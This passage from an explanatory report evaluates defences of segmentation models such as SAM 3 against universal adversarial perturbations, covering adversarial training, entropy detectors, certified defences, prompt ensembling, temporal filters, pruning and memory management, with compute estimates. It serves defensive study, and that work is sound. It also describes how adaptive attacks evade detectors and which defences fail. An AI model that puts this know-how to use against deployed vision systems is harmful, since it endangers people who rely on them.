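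The defence took a moderate amount of computation. If the fine-tuning used all 2,975 training images, 20 passes with five attack steps per image took 297,500 gradient computations, plus the weight updates. The attacker's street map took 178,500 gradient computations, so defending this small network took roughly twice as much computation as attacking it once.

### Hardening a model against every image

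The universal risk never exceeds the image-specific risk, so a model that withstands image-specific attacks also withstands universal ones within the same perturbation budget. The newer work on adversarial training is therefore relevant even where it doesn't test universal patterns.

Croce and colleagues found that earlier attempts to harden segmentation models were weak or didn't work. On Pascal VOC, their attacks reduced the mIoU of one hardened model, DDC-AT, from 76.0% on clean images to 0.1% at a budget of only 2/255. To get useful robustness, they had to train for longer than usual and take up to five attack steps per update. When they trained with two steps on ADE20K, attacks at 1/255 still reduced the mIoU from 36.4% to zero.

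By the earlier estimates, an attack step takes as much compute as two forward passes, and a training update as much as three. Five attack steps followed by one update on attacked images therefore take the equivalent of 5 × 2 + 3 = 13 forward passes, over four times the compute of a normal update. Adding an update on clean images, as in shared training, brings the total to 16. Longer training multiplies the compute again.

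Croce and colleagues reduced training time with PIR-AT, a method that starts from an encoder other researchers have already made robust as an ImageNet classifier. Such encoders are free to download. PIR-AT took as little as a sixth of the time needed for adversarial training from an ordinary encoder, and it produced more robust models. The table shows mIoU under the strongest combination of their image-specific attacks.

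| Dataset and model | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, UPerNet | 75.9% | 64.9% | 34.6% | 5.5% |
| ADE20K, UPerNet | 31.7% | 17.2% | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| ADE20K, Segmenter (a transformer) | 28.7% | 14.9% | 5.4% | 1.1% |

On clean Pascal VOC images, the hardened model scores only 1.3 percentage points below the same architecture after ordinary training, which scores 77.2%. Under attack at 1/255, the ordinarily trained model's mIoU drops to 0.6%. The hardened model keeps most of its accuracy at 4/255 and a little under half at 8/255.

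ADE20K has many more classes, and results on it are much worse. At 8/255, the hardened models keep less than a fifth of their clean mIoU. They might do much better against a universal pattern at that budget, but Croce and colleagues didn't test one. Promptable models are probably closer to the ADE20K case than to the Pascal VOC one, since they have to handle almost any object.

### Detecting an attack

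A defender can leave the segmentation model unchanged and add a detector that raises an alarm. Mummadi and colleagues mention two examples for classifiers. One adds classifiers that identify and reject universal perturbations, and the other puts a small network in front of the model to detect the pattern and compensate for it. Both make the system larger and slower, and their designers assumed an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

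The paper by Maag and colleagues proposes detecting attacks on segmentation models from the uncertainty of the output. A common measure of uncertainty at a pixel is the entropy of the class probabilities:

H = −Σ p · log p

If a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.11. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it is 1.03. Some uncertainty is normal along the edges of objects, but high entropy across the middle of a road could be a sign of tampering. An entropy-based detector needs little extra computation because the network already computes the probabilities.

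A detector for a camera has to have a very low false alarm rate. At 30 frames a second, a rate of 1% would produce 25,920 false alarms a day. A universal attack helps the defender here, because it affects frame after frame. Suppose a weak detector raises the alarm on 10% of attacked frames and 1% of clean ones. Over 1,000 frames, it would raise about 100 alarms during an attack and about 10 otherwise, which is easy to tell apart. (Neighbouring frames tend to produce the same errors, so the real difference would be less reliable than this.)

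An attacker who knows about the detector can mount an adaptive attack by adding a loss term that rewards confident wrong answers. The extra term makes it harder for the attacker to find a working pattern, but doesn't guarantee that the attack fails. Detection also doesn't restore the correct segmentation, so the system needs a safe fallback when the alarm sounds.

Some defences use filters to try to clean the image before segmentation. Croce and colleagues point out that researchers tested two of these defences only against attacks with few steps, and that stronger tests had already broken similar filters for classifiers.

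### What a certificate covers

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack of a specified kind can succeed, however clever the attacker is. The proof holds only for that kind of attack. For visible patches, a defender can use the fact that a patch touches only a small part of the picture:

1. Choose a set of overlapping strips so that any patch up to a certain size fits completely inside at least one of them.
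2. Segment the picture once as it is and once for each strip, with that strip covered.
3. Raise an alarm for any pixel where the results disagree.

Suppose every version of the clean picture, covered or uncovered, gives "pedestrian" for a pixel. Wherever an attacker puts a patch, one strip covers it completely, so that version still gives "pedestrian". If the patch changes the uncovered result to "road", the two results differ and the defence raises an alarm. The certificate applies only to patches up to the chosen size, and only to pixels that get the same label in every version without an attack. Each strip requires an extra forward pass.

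This proof is useless against a universal perturbation, because the pattern is still there in the uncovered part of every version. A different technique, randomised smoothing, covers changes to the whole picture. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an image, segments each copy and takes a majority vote at every pixel. If a share p of noisy copies gives the winning class, no perturbation smaller than this radius can change the vote:

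radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

- σ is the standard deviation of the noise, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33.
- The radius limits the perturbation's overall size, the square root of the sum of squared changes.

With strong noise of σ = 0.25, or about 64 levels out of 255, and 99% agreement, the certified radius is 0.58. A pattern that changes all 3,048,192 values of a SAM 3 image by 8/255 has an overall size of 54.8, about 94 times that radius. A certificate of this kind is therefore far too small to cover the universal perturbations in the attack papers, although a smoothed model might resist some of them without a proof.

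### Three repairs for SAM 3

Wang and colleagues tested their own attack, UCD, against two defences for still images and one for video. In prompt ensembling, the software prompts SAM 3 for the same thing with four wordings, for example "dog", "a photo of dog", "all dog" and "the visible dog". It merges the masks and keeps those whose average score passes the usual threshold. The idea is that the pattern may affect some wordings less than others.

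In head fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues retrained the layers that find objects and compute the presence score, using both clean and perturbed images. They left the image and text encoders unchanged. The table shows the average AP across five datasets.

| Defence | Clean images | Original UCD pattern | Pattern remade for the defended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 18.7% | Not applicable |
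| Prompt ensembling | 16.6% | 2.0% | Not tested |
| Head fine-tuning | 60.6% | 20.8% | 32.3% |

With prompt ensembling, SAM 3 does worse on clean images than the undefended model does under attack. The attack then lowers accuracy by only 14.5 percentage points, instead of 40.7, because SAM 3 has little accuracy left to lose. The drop on clean images is so large that the prompt wordings or the merging rule probably don't suit the model, so this result doesn't rule out other versions of prompt ensembling.

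Fine-tuning the head preserves clean accuracy but barely helps against the attack. Although the retraining used images with UCD perturbations, AP under the original pattern rose by only 2.1 points, and cgF1 under attack fell from 20.5 to 17.2. This is probably because the pattern damages the features in the encoder, which leaves the retrained layers little usable information. That would also fit the earlier finding that the feature term matters most to UCD.

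The adaptive result of 32.3% probably looks better for the defence only because of the short optimisation run discussed earlier. An attacker could reuse the old pattern, so the real gain from the defence is at most 2.1 percentage points, not the 13.5 implied by the adaptive result alone.

For video, Wang and colleagues tried a temporal filter that keeps an object only if its median score over several frames stays above the threshold and its mask overlaps enough with the last accepted mask. They repeated their earlier test with 1, 7 or 14 perturbed frames, again measuring AP on the clean frames that followed.

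| Perturbed frames | No filter, clean | No filter, attacked | Filter, clean | Filter, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 43.5% | 31.4% | 28.9% |
| 7 | 48.3% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 30.9% |
| 14 | 53.9% | 43.6% | 38.3% | 37.2% |

The filter almost removes the difference between clean and attacked videos when the attack covers 7 or 14 frames. But it lowers results on clean videos by about 16 percentage points, while the attack lowers results by only 4 to 10 points without the filter. In every row, an attacked video without the filter gets a better result than a clean video with it, so a defender would do better to leave the filter off.

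### Corruption and pruning

Zhou and colleagues tested AdvPCS, their attack on click, box and phrase prompts, against two general defences. One corrupts the image with simulated spatters or a change in colour saturation, which is meant to disrupt the adversarial pattern more than the picture. At the strongest setting, SAM 3's mIoU on clean images fell from about 70% to 40%. On attacked images it stayed below 15% at every setting.

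The other defence is pruning, which sets a model's smallest weights to zero. Developers normally use it to make models smaller and faster. Pruning 60% of the weights cut the clean mIoU from about 70% to below 5%, and the attacked mIoU stayed close to zero. We can learn little about the strength of AdvPCS from this result, because the pruned model barely worked even without an attack.

In their SAM 2 study, Zhou and colleagues tested the same two defences against UAP-SAM2, with a similar outcome. At a pruning ratio of 40%, clean accuracy had already dropped considerably, but accuracy under attack had hardly changed. They wrote in October 2025 that they chose these general methods because SAM 2 had no dedicated defence. Neither study reports an attack adapted to the corrupted or pruned models, but these defences are so weak that an attacker wouldn't need one.

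### Protecting the memory

In *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation*, Shen, Liu and Ding tested the widest range of defences, mostly on DAVIS17. Their attack, AUV, stayed effective when they blurred the frames, dropped some of them or pruned the model.

The blur test is the most informative of these. The strongest blur tested, with a standard deviation of one pixel, leaves only about 1% of a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next, but about three quarters of a wave that repeats every eight pixels. AUV still worked after this blur, which suggests that it doesn't depend on the finest detail. A stronger blur might remove more of the pattern, but it would also blur the outlines that a segmentation model has to find.

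Dropping frames was unlikely to help, because the pattern is still on every frame that remains. The jerkier video could disrupt an attack that relies on small differences between neighbouring frames, but AUV attacks the stored features directly.

Shen and colleagues also supplied a correct mask at regular intervals, as a user might when the model loses the object. AUV remained effective even with a correction every second frame, which would mean 900 corrected masks for a minute of video at 30 frames a second. Extra clicks at the start didn't help either, as SAM 3 scored 7.1 with one click and 6.9 with 16.

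Since AUV targets memory, Shen and colleagues tried changing how the model manages it. They used the larger SAM 2.1 model, which scores 89.0 with mask prompts on clean videos.

| Change to the memory | Score under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 12.1 |
| Drop 25% of later entries at random | 15.8 |
| Drop 50% | 16.4 |
| Drop 75% | 18.2 |
| SAM2Long: compare several possible memory histories | 15.9 |
| SAMURAI: use motion to choose what to remember | 20.7 |
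| DAM4SAM: remember similar-looking distractors | 15.8 |

The best of these, SAMURAI, recovers 8.6 of the 76.9 points that the attack removes. Random dropping always keeps the memory entry from the prompted frame, which is the entry AUV is designed to corrupt. The other three methods choose among memories built from perturbed frames, so there may be no good memory to choose. SAM2Long does not reduce accuracy on clean videos, where it scores 89.4, but it has to track several histories at once.

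### Retraining the encoder

In all four studies, the researchers who designed the attack also chose the defences. They had no strong reason to look for the defence most likely to defeat their own method, and several of the defences they chose were unlikely to work. None of the studies tested adversarial training of the whole of SAM 3, including its image encoder. The results therefore show only that some lightweight defences fail, and the model may still be defensible.

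Adversarially training the encoder is worth trying because every prompt depends on the encoder, the attacks do much of their damage there, and Mummadi et al. and Croce et al. both gained robustness by training whole networks. Shared perturbations would suit this training, since they take no more computation than separate ones.

The computation may be affordable if developers fine-tune the published model instead of training a new one from scratch. Suppose they use 100,000 images and, for each one, run five attack steps, one update on the attacked image and one on the clean image. Each pass would then take about 700,000 gradient computations. At the rates assumed earlier, one second per computation and $2 an hour, a pass would take 194 hours on one graphics card and cost about $390, and 20 passes would cost about $7,800. Updating the weights also takes more memory than updating a pattern,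 so a single workstation card might not have enough.

The loss in accuracy is harder to predict. SAM 3 must recognise a huge range of phrases, and fine-tuning it on a limited set of images could make it worse at phrases those images don't cover. Developers would have to measure clean accuracy on both rare and common objects, then attack the finished model with patterns made for it. That attack would need to run for longer than UCD's 200 updates to be a strong enough test.
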